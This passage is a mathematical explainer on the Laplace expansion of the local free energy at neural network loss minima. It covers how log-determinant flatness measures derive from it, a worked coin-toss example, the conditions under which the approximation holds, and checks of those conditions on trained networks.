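# The free energy expansion at neural network loss minima and the flatness measures drawn from it

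## What the free energy of a minimum measures

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters until a loss function reaches a low value. In a large network, many parameter settings have nearly the same training loss but can give different predictions on new data. The free energy of a minimum is a score for one such setting that combines how well the network fits the training data with how far the parameters can move before the fit gets worse. The score comes from Bayesian statistics, where it is minus the logarithm of a probability, and its name comes from statistical physics. If the loss around the minimum is bowl-shaped, Laplace's approximation gives a short formula for the score. One term depends on how steeply the bowl curves, and many researchers define flatness by that term.

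### From the loss to the free energy

Take a network with d parameters, collected in a vector w, and n training examples with inputs x_i and labels y_i. For each input the network gives a probability to every possible label. The training loss is the average negative log-likelihood:

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i, w)

The training loss L_n(w) is the average negative log probability that the network gives to the observed labels, so it is low when those probabilities are high. A classifier's cross-entropy loss has this form. Mean squared error does too, up to constants, if the model treats the labels as its outputs plus Gaussian noise. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes L_n(w) from the population loss L(w), which is the same quantity averaged over the whole data distribution. All logarithms here are natural, so the loss is measured in nats,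 each about 1.44 bits.

Multiplying the average loss L_n(w) by −n and exponentiating gives exp(−nL_n(w)), the probability that the network with parameters w assigns to all the training labels together. Small differences in average loss can change this probability greatly. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.01 changes it by a factor of e^100.

A Bayesian analysis adds a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameters that expresses which values are plausible before any data arrive. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, which has the same effect on the best-fitting parameters as weight decay. Bayes' theorem then says that the posterior density, the plausibility of w after seeing the data, is proportional to exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w). To make this product integrate to one, we divide it by

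Z_n = ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

Z_n, called the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the probability of the training labels averaged over parameters drawn from the prior. A model can have one parameter setting that fits perfectly and still have low evidence if nearly all of its prior probability is on settings that fit badly.

The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that it is small when the model, including its prior, predicted the data well. In physics, free energy is expected energy minus entropy (with the temperature set to one), and in equilibrium this equals minus the log of the sum of exp(−energy) over all states. The Bayesian formula has the same structure, with nL_n(w) as the energy and the prior as the weight on each state.

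*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) uses a baseline for free energy, a null model that has no parameters and gives every class equal probability. For 800 examples with two classes, the null model's free energy is 800 log 2, or about 555 nats. If a classifier has a higher free energy on the same data, the evidence favours uniform guessing.

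### Restricting the integral to one minimum

F_n describes an entire model, while a training run delivers a single point w₀. To score that point, restrict the integral to a small ball B around it:

Z_n(B) = ∫_B exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

F_n(B) = −log Z_n(B)

F_n(B) is the local free energy. It has a direct probabilistic meaning, because Z_n(B)/Z_n is the posterior probability that the parameters lie in B. For two separate balls B₁ and B₂ around two minima, the unknown Z_n cancels from the ratio of their posterior probabilities:

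Z_n(B₁)/Z_n(B₂) = exp(−ΔF), where ΔF = F_n(B₁) − F_n(B₂)

If one minimum has a local free energy 3 nats below another's, the ball around it holds about 20 times as much posterior probability. At 10 nats the factor is about 22,000. Z_n cancels from this ratio, so we can compare the two minima without computing it, which nobody can do for a deep network.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea from two balls to a set of regions that covers the parameter space. The evidence is then a sum of one contribution per region, and since the contributions are exponentials, the largest is usually much larger than the rest. Most of the posterior probability therefore lies in the region with the lowest local free energy, which need not contain the point of lowest loss. Unlike the definition above, the paper's definition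 rescales the prior so that it integrates to one inside each region. To compare regions, one therefore has to add minus the log of each region's original prior mass to its free energy before taking differences.

Many of the regions are copies of each other. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of k units gives up to k! equivalent minima. A ball around w₀ contains only one of them. Leaving out the others doesn't affect a comparison between two minima with equally many copies, but it means F_n(B) does not estimate F_n for the whole model.

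A difference in local free energy measures the relative weight of two minima under the Bayesian posterior, but not how often training ends up in each. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, follows noisy estimates of the gradient downhill and does not sample from the posterior. Levine treats the link between stochastic gradient descent and the posterior as an open question.

### Curvature and the volume of low loss

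How much room a minimum has depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the per-example loss L_n at w₀. With two parameters the picture is easy to draw. At the bottom of a smooth bowl the slope is zero, and if we measure displacements u₁ and u₂ along the bowl's own axes, the loss near the bottom is approximately

L_n(w) ≈ L_n(w₀) + ½(h₁u₁² + h₂u₂²)

h₁ and h₂ are the eigenvalues of H, and each is the curvature along one axis. The axes are the eigenvectors of H, and each usually involves several weights.

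Now choose a tolerance ε and ask which parameters keep the loss within ε of its minimum. They fill an ellipse with half-widths √(2ε/h₁) and √(2ε/h₂). Its area is 2πε/√(h₁h₂), and h₁h₂ is the determinant of H. Raising either curvature by a factor of 100 makes the ellipse ten times narrower in that direction and cuts the area to a tenth. Four bowls at ε = 0.01 show how this works out:

| Eigenvalues | Largest eigenvalue | Sum of eigenvalues (trace) | Area within tolerance | ½ log det H |
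|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.0063 | 2.3 |
| 100 and 1 | 100 | 101 | 0.0063 | 2.3 |
| 100 and 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 | 0.063 | 0 |

The last bowl is steep in one direction and nearly level in the other, and its area equals that of the first. It is sharper than the bowl with eigenvalues 10 and 10 if judged by the largest eigenvalue or the trace, although its area is ten times as large.

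*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes the eigenvalues of the Hessian as perhaps the most natural way to measure flatness, since sharp minima have many large positive eigenvalues and flat minima have mostly small ones. This leaves open how to combine the eigenvalues into one number, and *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) notes that the field has no commonly agreed definition of flatness. The argument for using the determinant is that it sets the volume of the minimum, which enters the free energy. In *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018) take minus half the average log-eigenvalue as the entropy of a minimum, so wider minima have higher entropy. Balsubramani (2026) calls the log-determinant the informationally natural sharpness in *Exact information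 accounting for SGD methods*.

In d dimensions the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, whose volume V(ε) is a constant times ε^(d/2)/√(det H). The constant depends only on d. Taking minus the logarithm gives

−log V(ε) = (d/2) log(1/ε) + ½ log det H + constant

The ball B is necessary here as well. *On the geometry of flat minima* gives the example (x₁x₂ − 1)², a loss whose minima form a hyperbola that extends to infinity. The area where the loss is within any given tolerance of its minimum is infinite unless it is restricted to a bounded region.

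### Wide minima need fewer bits

Minus the logarithm of a volume is also the length of the message needed to tell someone where in an agreed region the good parameters lie. If they fill half of the region, the message takes one bit, and if they fill a thousandth, it takes about ten. In the table above, raising one eigenvalue from 1 to 100 while the other stays at 1 adds 3.3 bits, which equals the 2.3 nats in the last column.

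Two papers from the 1990s brought this reading to neural networks. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) describes a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the weights and then the network's errors, so the receiver can reconstruct every output exactly. The best network has the shortest total message. If the sender codes every weight to the same fine precision with a fixed Gaussian code, minimizing the message length amounts to ordinary weight decay. Hinton and van Camp considered the uniform precision wasteful, because some weights can be quite imprecise without much effect on the predictions.

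They therefore let the sender describe each weight by a Gaussian distribution Q, and counted its message length as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the agreed prior P, a standard measure of how far Q departs from P. The "bits back" argument justifies this count. The sender uses random bits to pick an exact weight from Q. Once the receiver has the correct outputs, he can rerun the learning algorithm, reconstruct Q and recover those random bits, so they do not count towards the message length. If P and Q have the same centre, a weight takes about 4.1 nats when Q is a hundred times narrower than P, and 1.8 when it is ten times narrower. Around a minimum, the posterior width along a direction of curvature h is roughly 1/√(nh), so four times the curvature halves the width and adds log 2 nats. This is the same ½ log h as in the volume formula. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational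 Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the coding trick to Wallace in 1990 and point out that its message length also gives a bound on the evidence.

In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) train networks to find flat minima, which they define as large connected regions of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They approximate such a region by a box centred on the current weights. To code a weight, they repeatedly halve the interval of its possible values, writing one bit each time, until the remaining interval fits inside the box. The total number of bits is minus the logarithm of the box's volume, up to a constant, and their algorithm minimizes an approximation to this total along with the training error. The box's edges are parallel to the weight axes, so it misses correlations between weights that the determinant of the Hessian takes into account.

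On a noisy classification task with 200 training points, where the lowest possible error rate is 9.27 per cent, the ten networks trained with their method exceeded that rate by at most 0.25 percentage points. Ten networks trained with ordinary backpropagation exceeded it by 1.10 to 1.37 points. The networks had only 20 hidden units, of which the method left one in use, so the result is weak evidence about flatness in large networks.

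The remaining choice is the tolerance. A looser tolerance reduces the number of bits needed to send the weights but worsens the fit. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, analyze a modern version of the two-part message and find that the best tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, since we can't distinguish parameters any more finely than that from n examples. Setting the tolerance ε to 1/n in the volume formula gives (d/2) log n + ½ log det H, plus a constant.

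### The expansion and its uses

Adding the cost of the remaining errors gives the approximation known as the Laplace expansion of the local free energy:

F_n(B) ≈ nL_n(w₀) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H + constants

The first term is the total training loss at the minimum, and it grows in proportion to n. The second is a charge for the number of parameters. More data narrow the acceptable range of each parameter like 1/√n, which costs half a log n apiece. The third is the log-determinant term, half the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's eigenvalues. It does not grow systematically with n, but it can be very large in a big network: doubling every eigenvalue adds about 0.35 nats per parameter, or some 350,000 nats for a million parameters. The constants include minus the log of the prior density at w₀, which can differ from one minimum to another. (The next section proves the formula.)

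The free energy is useful as a single score, with lower values better, that does not require a test set. The simplest use is to compare two minima of the same network on the same data. The parameter-count term is then identical for both, so if their losses and prior densities also match, only the log-determinant term differs. A comparison between different models, such as a small network and a large one, needs every term because the parameter count d changes. Researchers who compare training methods, such as small-batch and large-batch training, compute the score or just its log-determinant term for the networks each method produces and look for a consistent difference. Only the full sum approximates a posterior probability, so a paper that reports log det H alone relies on the other terms being equal or on a further argument that curvature matters.

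The formula also assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped around the minimum. A model is regular if distinct parameters always give distinct distributions and its Fisher information (the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood, averaged over data drawn from the model itself) is positive definite everywhere. All other models, including neural networks, are singular.

A single hidden unit is enough to cause the problem. If all its outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. The loss is flat in those directions, so the corresponding eigenvalues of H are zero and log det H is minus infinity. The local free energy F_n(B) remains finite because the ball and the prior limit the volume. Lau and colleagues therefore describe the log-determinant as ill-defined for neural networks and replace d/2 with the local learning coefficient, which measures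 how the volume shrinks with the tolerance.

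## Deriving the expansion term by term

Laplace's method replaces the integral in the local free energy with one that has an exact answer. Close to a minimum the loss is nearly quadratic, so exp(−nL_n(w)) is nearly a Gaussian bell curve, and the volume under a Gaussian has a simple formula. With every constant written out, the result is

F_n(B) = nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(ŵ) + O(1/n)

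Here ŵ is the point in the ball B with the lowest training loss, and H is the Hessian of the average loss at ŵ. O(1/n) is an error that stays below a constant divided by n for large n, with d fixed.

### Doing the integral

A Taylor expansion of the total loss around ŵ gives

nL_n(w) = nL_n(ŵ) + (n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ) + terms of third and higher order

The first-order term vanishes because the gradient is zero at a minimum inside the ball. In coordinates u along the eigenvectors of H, the quadratic form (w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ) is h₁u₁² + … + h_du_d², as in the earlier two-parameter picture.

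The integrand is appreciable only where nh_iu_i² is not much larger than one, so the region that matters shrinks like 1/√n as data accumulate. To keep it at a fixed size, use the stretched coordinates v = √n(w − ŵ). Each of the d coordinates grows by a factor of √n, so dw = n^(−d/2) dv, and the integral becomes

Z_n(B) = exp(−nL_n(ŵ)) n^(−d/2) ∫ exp(−½vᵀHv − C(v)/√n − Q(v)/n − …) φ(ŵ + v/√n) dv

C(v) is a cubic polynomial built from the third derivatives of the loss, and Q(v) is a quartic built from the fourth. The quadratic part no longer contains n explicitly, while the cubic and quartic parts shrink as n grows. The prior hardly changes over a region of width 1/√n, so we can replace it with its value at ŵ and take it outside the integral. In the new coordinates the ball's radius grows like √n, and the Gaussian is negligible beyond it, so we can integrate over all of space with an exponentially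 small error.

What remains is a product of d one-dimensional Gaussian integrals, each equal to √(2π/h_i):

∫ exp(−½vᵀHv) dv = (2π)^(d/2) / √(det H)

Collecting the factors gives

Z_n(B) ≈ exp(−nL_n(ŵ)) · n^(−d/2) · (2π)^(d/2) · (det H)^(−1/2) · φ(ŵ)

Minus the logarithm of this product is the expansion, with one term for each factor.

The cubic part has size 1/√n, so one might expect an error of that size. But it is an odd function: its value at −v is minus its value at v, and the two cancel under a symmetric Gaussian. The slope of the prior cancels in the same way. The first corrections that survive come from the quartic part, the square of the cubic part, the prior's curvature, and the product of the prior's slope with the cubic part, and all of these have size 1/n. For one parameter and a flat prior, the correction to the free energy is

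(1/n) · [L⁗/(8h²) − 5(L‴)²/(24h³)]

where L‴ and L⁗ are the third and fourth derivatives of L_n at ŵ. Balasubramanian (1997), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, carries out the same √n rescaling and gives the 1/n correction for any number of parameters. He treats 1/n as a temperature, which makes the whole calculation a low-temperature expansion of the kind physicists use.

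### The order of each term

| Term | Where it comes from | As n grows, d fixed | As d grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| nL_n(ŵ) | Height of the likelihood at its peak | Proportional to n | No fixed rule |
| (d/2) log n | Narrowing of the peak with more data | Proportional to log n | Proportional to d |
| ½ log det H | Curvature at the peak | Levels off | Sum of d logarithms |
| −(d/2) log 2π | Volume under a Gaussian | Constant | Proportional to d |
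| −log φ(ŵ) | Prior density at the peak | Levels off | Sum of d terms if the prior treats weights independently |
| Remainder | Departure from a quadratic | Proportional to 1/n | Can grow like d² or faster |

The log-determinant term levels off because H is an average over examples. As n grows, H approaches the Hessian of the population loss, and its determinant approaches a fixed number. The term therefore has the same order in n as the 2π term and the prior term, so there is no general reason to keep one of the three and drop the others.

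We can also sort the terms by direction:

(d/2) log n + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π = Σ_i ½ log(nh_i/2π)

Each summand is minus the logarithm of √(2π/(nh_i)), the effective width of the peak along one axis. Increasing the amount of data n a hundredfold narrows the peak as much as increasing the curvature h_i a hundredfold. Since n is the same at every minimum of a network, differences in width between minima come only from the h_i.

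An "order one" term stays bounded as n increases, but it can still be large. Suppose a network has a million parameters, 50,000 training examples and Hessian eigenvalues whose geometric mean is 0.01. The log n term is then 5.4 million nats, the log-determinant term −2.3 million and the 2π term −0.9 million. These numbers assume that the formula is valid, which may not hold for a real network. The next section tests this assumption.

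A Gaussian prior with precision α simplifies the constants. Its density at ŵ contributes (d/2) log 2π − (d/2) log α + (α/2)‖ŵ‖², so the two 2π terms cancel:

F_n(B) ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (α/2)‖ŵ‖² + ½ Σ_i log(nh_i/α)

Each direction now adds to the free energy half the logarithm of the ratio of the precision from the data to the precision from the prior.

### Thirty heads in a hundred tosses

We can do the integral exactly for a coin-toss model. The model has one parameter, the probability θ of heads, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The data are one particular sequence of 100 tosses with 30 heads. Bilodeau, Tang and Stringer use the same model to study the error of Laplace's method in *On the Tightness of the Laplace Approximation for Statistical Inference* (2022).

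The average loss is L_n(θ) = −0.3 log θ − 0.7 log(1 − θ). It is lowest at θ = 0.3, where its value is 0.61086, so the loss term is 61.086. Half of log 100 is 2.303. The second derivative at the minimum is 0.3/0.3² + 0.7/0.7² = 4.762, and half its logarithm is 0.780. The 2π term is −0.919. The prior density is 1 everywhere, so its logarithm is zero. The sum is

61.086 + 2.303 + 0.780 − 0.919 = 63.250

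The exact evidence is 30! × 70!/101!, and minus its logarithm is 63.257. Keeping the proportion of heads at 30 per cent and changing only the number of tosses shows how each term behaves:

| Tosses | Loss term | ½ log n | ½ log h | −½ log 2π | Laplace total | Exact | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.109 | 1.151 | 0.780 | −0.919 | 7.121 | 7.185 | 0.0641 |
| 100 | 61.086 | 2.303 | 0.780 | −0.919 | 63.250 | 63.257 | 0.0068 |
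| 1,000 | 610.864 | 3.454 | 0.780 | −0.919 | 614.180 | 614.180 | 0.0007 |

The curvature term is the same in all three rows, and the gap shrinks about tenfold each time n grows tenfold. The one-parameter correction formula predicts a gap of 0.6865/n. Adding this to the total for 100 tosses reduces the error from 0.0068 nats to 0.00005.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the 1/n rate cannot be improved in general. If the coin's true probability of heads is between 0.25 and 0.75, the relative error in the evidence is at least 1/(26n) for all sufficiently large n, so any theorem with a faster rate would have to exclude coin tossing. The coin example is accurate because it has a hundred observations for a single well-determined parameter, and its accuracy does not indicate how well the approximation works with millions of parameters.

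### The formal conditions

The derivation assumed that the peak is smooth, curved in every direction and away from the edge of the region, and that no other part of the region competes with it. Bilodeau and colleagues state conditions that make this precise. They require a point w*, a radius δ > 0, and positive constants M, a, b, c, c₁ and c₂ that do not depend on n. The number of parameters is fixed. Write J_n(w) for the total loss minus the log prior, nL_n(w) − log φ(w). The first four conditions must hold with a probability that approaches one as n grows:

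1. J_n is at least four times differentiable, and within distance δ of w* its value and its partial derivatives up to fourth order are smaller than nM in absolute value.
2. Within the same distance, every eigenvalue of the Hessian of J_n lies between na and nb.
3. Everywhere farther than δ from w*, the total loss nL_n exceeds its value at w* by at least nc.
4. The minimizer of J_n approaches w* at a rate of essentially 1/√n. Formally, its distance from w*, multiplied by √n and divided by any function of n that goes to infinity, goes to zero.
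5. The prior density within distance δ of w* lies between c₁ and c₂.

Under these conditions there is a constant C such that the ratio of the exact evidence to Laplace's approximation differs from one by at most C/n, again with probability approaching one. The theorem does not require the model to be correct or the observations to be independent. It also applies to a local free energy if we treat the ball B as the whole parameter space. Condition 3 then concerns only points inside B, so better minima elsewhere do not violate it.

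Condition 2 excludes flat directions. Its lower limit na must hold throughout a neighbourhood whose size does not shrink with n, so a positive determinant at the minimum is not enough. Bilodeau and colleagues expand around the minimum of J_n, which includes the prior, whereas the derivation above expands around the minimum of L_n. With d fixed and a smooth prior, both versions have an error of order 1/n. For the coin, the two versions coincide because the prior is flat.

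### When the number of parameters grows too

The constant C depends on d. Suppose, for instance, that each example consists of one toss of each of d unrelated coins, and every coin comes up heads in 30 of 100 examples. The free energies of the separate coins add, and so do the errors. With a thousand coins, the total error is 6.8 nats, which makes the evidence wrong by a factor of about 900.

When the parameters interact, the error can grow faster. Katsevich (2024), in *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions*, proves that the usual expansion remains valid when d grows with n, provided the higher derivatives of the loss do not grow too quickly relative to its curvature. The successive corrections are then at most of order d²/n, (d²/n)², and so on. Katsevich uses a quartic loss to show that corrections can reach this size, and proves that logistic regression with random inputs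 satisfies the same bounds with high probability. The earlier results she reviews all required d³, rather than d², to be small compared with n.

The d²/n rule depends on the size of the higher derivatives. If they are larger, Katsevich multiplies d²/n by a factor τ² that measures their growth. With no restriction on the derivatives, the corrections can grow as any power of d. In special cases τ can be small, which allows more parameters for the same n.

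With 50,000 examples, d² is smaller than n only for models with fewer than 224 parameters. Statisticians who apply Laplace's method to small models use a looser rule of thumb of about 20 observations per parameter, which would allow 2,500 parameters. At that size d²/n is 125, so the rule does not extend safely from small models to large ones. Most neural networks exceed both limits by a wide margin. The classical theorem therefore gives no reason to trust the approximation for these networks, although it could still be accurate for a particular one.

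### Which terms earlier authors kept

Laplace introduced the method in a 1774 memoir on the probability of causes. Bilodeau and colleagues credit Olver with first proving, in 1968, that its relative error is of order 1/n. Later authors used the expansion for different purposes and kept different parts of it.

*Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (Schwarz, 1978) addresses the choice between models with different numbers of parameters, such as polynomials of different degrees. Maximum likelihood always picks the largest model, since extra parameters can only improve the fit. Schwarz instead picks the model with the largest value of the maximized log-likelihood minus (d/2) log n, which in the notation used here means minimizing nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n. Twice this quantity is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

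Schwarz proved the result for exponential families, which include the Gaussian and coin-tossing models, with competing models that are linear subspaces of the parameter space. He first takes a log-likelihood that is exactly quadratic, with the same curvature in every direction. The remainder then includes (d/2) log(π/λ), where λ is half the curvature, which combines the log-determinant and 2π terms. He then bounds a general log-likelihood near its peak between two quadratics, which is enough to show that the remainder stays bounded as n grows.

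Dropping the remainder makes the criterion independent of the prior, as Schwarz wanted, but leaves an error that does not vanish as n grows. For 100 tosses of the coin, half the BIC is 63.389, which is 0.132 nats too high, and with more tosses at the same proportion of heads the error approaches 0.139. Such an error hardly matters when the competing models differ by several nats and the gap widens with n. It matters a great deal for two minima of the same network, because flatness enters only through the terms that Schwarz dropped. The minima have the same d and n, so the BIC ranks them by training loss alone.

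MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, kept the curvature and the prior. He writes the evidence as the best-fit likelihood multiplied by an Occam factor:

Occam factor = φ(ŵ) (2π)^(d/2) (det A)^(−1/2)

A is the Hessian of minus the log posterior, so it includes both the summed loss and the prior. Here ŵ is the peak of the posterior. With one parameter and a uniform prior, the Occam factor is the posterior width divided by the prior width. For the coin, the effective posterior width is √(2π/476.2) = 0.115 and the prior width is 1, so about 11 per cent of the original range remains plausible after 100 tosses. Minus the logarithm of the Occam factor is 2.164, which equals the sum of the three terms after the loss in the coin calculation.

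MacKay notes that the formula is exact for the linear interpolation models in his paper because their log posterior is quadratic. He extended the method to neural networks in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, where the log evidence again includes −½ log det A. During the 1990s, statisticians made Laplace's method a routine way to compute Bayes factors, the ratios of evidence between two models. They distinguished the full approximation, whose relative error vanishes as n grows, from Schwarz's shorter criterion, whose relative error generally does not.

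Balasubramanian kept every constant and used a particular prior. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to √(det J(w)), where J is the Fisher information of a single example. It gives equal weight to equally distinguishable probability distributions, however one labels them with parameters. Let V be the integral of √(det J) over the parameter space. Substituting this prior into the expansion gives

F_n = nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log(det H/det J) + log V + O(1/n)

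The curvature of the loss now appears only through its ratio to the Fisher information. Balasubramanian interprets this ratio as a measure of robustness, by which a model scores better if many distinguishable parameter settings fit the data well. The last constant, log V, is larger for models that can express more distinguishable distributions.

If the model is correct, H and J approach the same matrix as n grows, and the log-determinant term disappears. *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning* (Sun and Nielsen, 2019) starts from this shorter version, which has no term for curvature at the minimum. For the coin, H and J are both 1/(0.3 × 0.7) at θ = 0.3, so they cancel exactly, and V is π. The approximation is then 61.086 + 1.384 + 1.145 = 63.615, against an exact value of 63.618. Only the prior has changed from the earlier calculation. Whether a free energy rewards low curvature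 therefore depends on how the prior density varies between the minima.

### The log-determinant beside a bounded remainder

When they discuss earlier work on flat minima, Lau and colleagues write the Laplace result as

F_n(B) = nL_n(w*) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H(w*) + O_P(1)

O_P(1) stands for a random quantity that is bounded in probability, meaning that for any chosen probability below one, its absolute value stays below some fixed limit with at least that probability, however large n becomes. In a regular model, the term ½ log det H is also bounded as n grows, so it can be included in the O_P(1) remainder. The equation would still be correct if we deleted this term, doubled it or changed its sign. As a statement about large n, the equation therefore contains no more information than Schwarz's.

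In the coin example, including only the log-determinant constant gives a worse estimate than omitting both constants. The loss and log n terms alone give 63.389, an error of 0.132. Adding the log-determinant but not the 2π term gives 64.169, an error of 0.912, because the two constants nearly cancel when both are included.

A calculation that uses log det H must therefore keep the other constants or show that they cancel. Lau and colleagues note that Balasubramanian kept all the terms of order one. For two minima of the same network on the same data, the constants cancel if the prior densities at the minima are equal. Under a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the densities are equal when the two weight vectors have the same length.

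### Two common slips

One slip comes from mixing two definitions of the Hessian. Deep learning software usually averages the loss over examples, whereas statisticians usually sum it. The Hessian of the summed loss is nH, and multiplying a d × d matrix by n multiplies its determinant by n^d:

½ log det(nH) = (d/2) log n + ½ log det H

Lauritzen, in *Bayesian Asymptotics*, writes the posterior's normalizing constant both with n inside the determinant and with n outside it. Both forms are correct, but the summed Hessian already accounts for (d/2) log n, so a formula that uses it must not add that term again. For the coin, the summed curvature is 476.2, and half its logarithm is 3.083, the sum of 2.303 and 0.780. Adding 2.303 again raises the free energy to 65.553 and makes the evidence ten times too small.

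Smith and Le's formula is C(ŵ) + ½ Σ_i log(λ_i/λ), where C is the summed loss plus the weight-decay penalty, the λ_i are the eigenvalues of its Hessian, and λ is the prior precision, here called α. It has no separate log n term because each λ_i already includes n, being equal to nh_i + α for a Gaussian prior. It is easy to lose (d/2) log n by using the eigenvalues of the average loss, or to count it twice by adding a separate term. If the sum includes every direction, either error cancels when comparing minima with equal d and n, but not when comparing networks of different sizes. Smith and Le also suggest leaving out eigenvalues smaller than λ. Using the wrong Hessian then changes which directions enter the sum, so it can distort even a comparison within one network.

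The other slip is to evaluate the loss at the wrong minimum. The formula of Lau and colleagues uses w*, a minimum of the population loss L, while the derivation above uses ŵ, a minimum of the training loss L_n. The two points differ by about 1/√n, which looks negligible, but the loss term multiplies the effect by n. Expanding around ŵ gives

nL_n(w*) − nL_n(ŵ) ≈ (n/2)(w* − ŵ)ᵀH(w* − ŵ)

In a regular, correctly specified model, √n(ŵ − w*) is approximately Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹. The right-hand side is then half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d/2 and standard deviation √(d/2). With 10,000 parameters, the loss term would be about 5,000 nats higher at w* than at ŵ, with a standard deviation of about 71. If the model is misspecified, the mean becomes ½ tr(H⁻¹G), where G is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients at w*.

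Suppose the coin's true probability of heads is 0.35. The loss term at 0.35 is 61.649, 0.563 higher than at 0.3. The log-determinant term falls from 0.780 to 0.706 because the curvature is slightly lower. The total is 63.739, and the error grows from 0.007 to 0.482 nats.

The gap does not grow with n, so it does not affect the coefficient of log n, which Lau and colleagues study. It does affect any claim about the log-determinant, which has the same order in n. The gap also does not reliably cancel when comparing two population minima of the same network. In the correctly specified case its mean is d/2 at both minima, but its random part can differ. If the two random parts were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of √d, or 100 nats for 10,000 parameters. Using the training loss and the Hessian at ŵ avoids the problem.

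## Checking the assumptions on a trained network

The expansion holds at ŵ, an exact minimum of the training loss where every Hessian eigenvalue is positive. A training run stops at a point w₀ that may have neither property. Before computing log det H at w₀, one should check that the gradient is zero, the eigenvalues are positive, the loss is smooth, n is large relative to d, and the quadratic approximation is accurate where the posterior mass lies. Large networks usually fail several of these checks.

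### The gradient at the end of training

At a point with a nonzero gradient g, the Taylor expansion keeps a linear term. Let g_i be the component of g along the eigenvector with eigenvalue h_i. If h_i is positive, the quadratic is lowest at a distance |g_i|/h_i from w₀, and the total loss there is lower by n g_i²/(2h_i). A formula evaluated at w₀ therefore puts the free energy too high by

n Σ_i g_i²/(2h_i)

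provided the quadratic is accurate as far as its lowest point. The norm of the gradient does not determine this error, because dividing by h_i gives flat directions much more weight. With 10,000 examples, a gradient component of 0.001 adds 0.0005 nats in a direction of curvature 10, but 5 nats in a direction of curvature 0.001. The test requires the gradient over the whole training set, since gradients from small batches stay noisy even at an exact minimum.

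*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) estimates how this sum divides among the directions for a 168-million-parameter language model. At the end of training, the contribution of the i-th direction fell with i only as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.6), so slowly that the many flat directions together contribute more than the few steep ones. The measurement uses parameters rescaled as in the Adam optimizer, a rescaling that leaves the sum unchanged.

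Many networks fail even the simpler test of whether the gradient norm falls during training. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that the full-batch gradient norm fell for a CIFAR-10 image classifier and the language model BERT, hardly fell for GPT-2, and rose for an ImageNet classifier, although the loss kept improving in the last two cases. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025), the gradient norm of a language model with 120 million parameters more than doubles towards the end of the run. A level loss curve is not evidence of a minimum either. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, found that weights can still move far through flat regions after the loss appears to have converged.

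Sometimes the loss has no minimum, because once a classifier labels every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs always lowers the cross-entropy loss. *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path* (2019) shows the weight norms of CIFAR-10 networks still growing slowly after the training loss is near zero. Weight decay stops this growth but causes another problem in networks with normalization layers. These layers make the output independent of the scale of the weights before them, so shrinking those weights always reduces the penalty without changing the fit. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) argues that for this reason the loss may have no useful stationary point near the training path.

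The final weights may also not be at a minimum because many training runs stop according to a validation metric rather than a low training loss, as *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) points out. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) examines Laplace estimates of the evidence when the expansion point is not a minimum.

### Gradient-flat points

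One remedy is to continue from w₀ with a method that searches for critical points, where the gradient is exactly zero. Newton's method jumps to the point where the local quadratic has zero gradient, and other methods minimize half the squared gradient norm, ½‖g‖². Both can stall at points that aren't critical. The gradient of ½‖g‖² is Hg, which is zero when g is zero but also when g is nonzero and lies in directions of zero curvature. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) call such a point gradient-flat in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*. The loss there slopes steadily along the gradient, and the second derivatives don't show where the slope ends.

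Their example is the function

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40

Its only critical point is (−3, 0). At (√2, 0) the slope along x is 3.34, but the second derivative along x, 3x² − 6, is zero. The slope is steeper on either side, so a method that reduces the gradient norm settles at (√2, 0).

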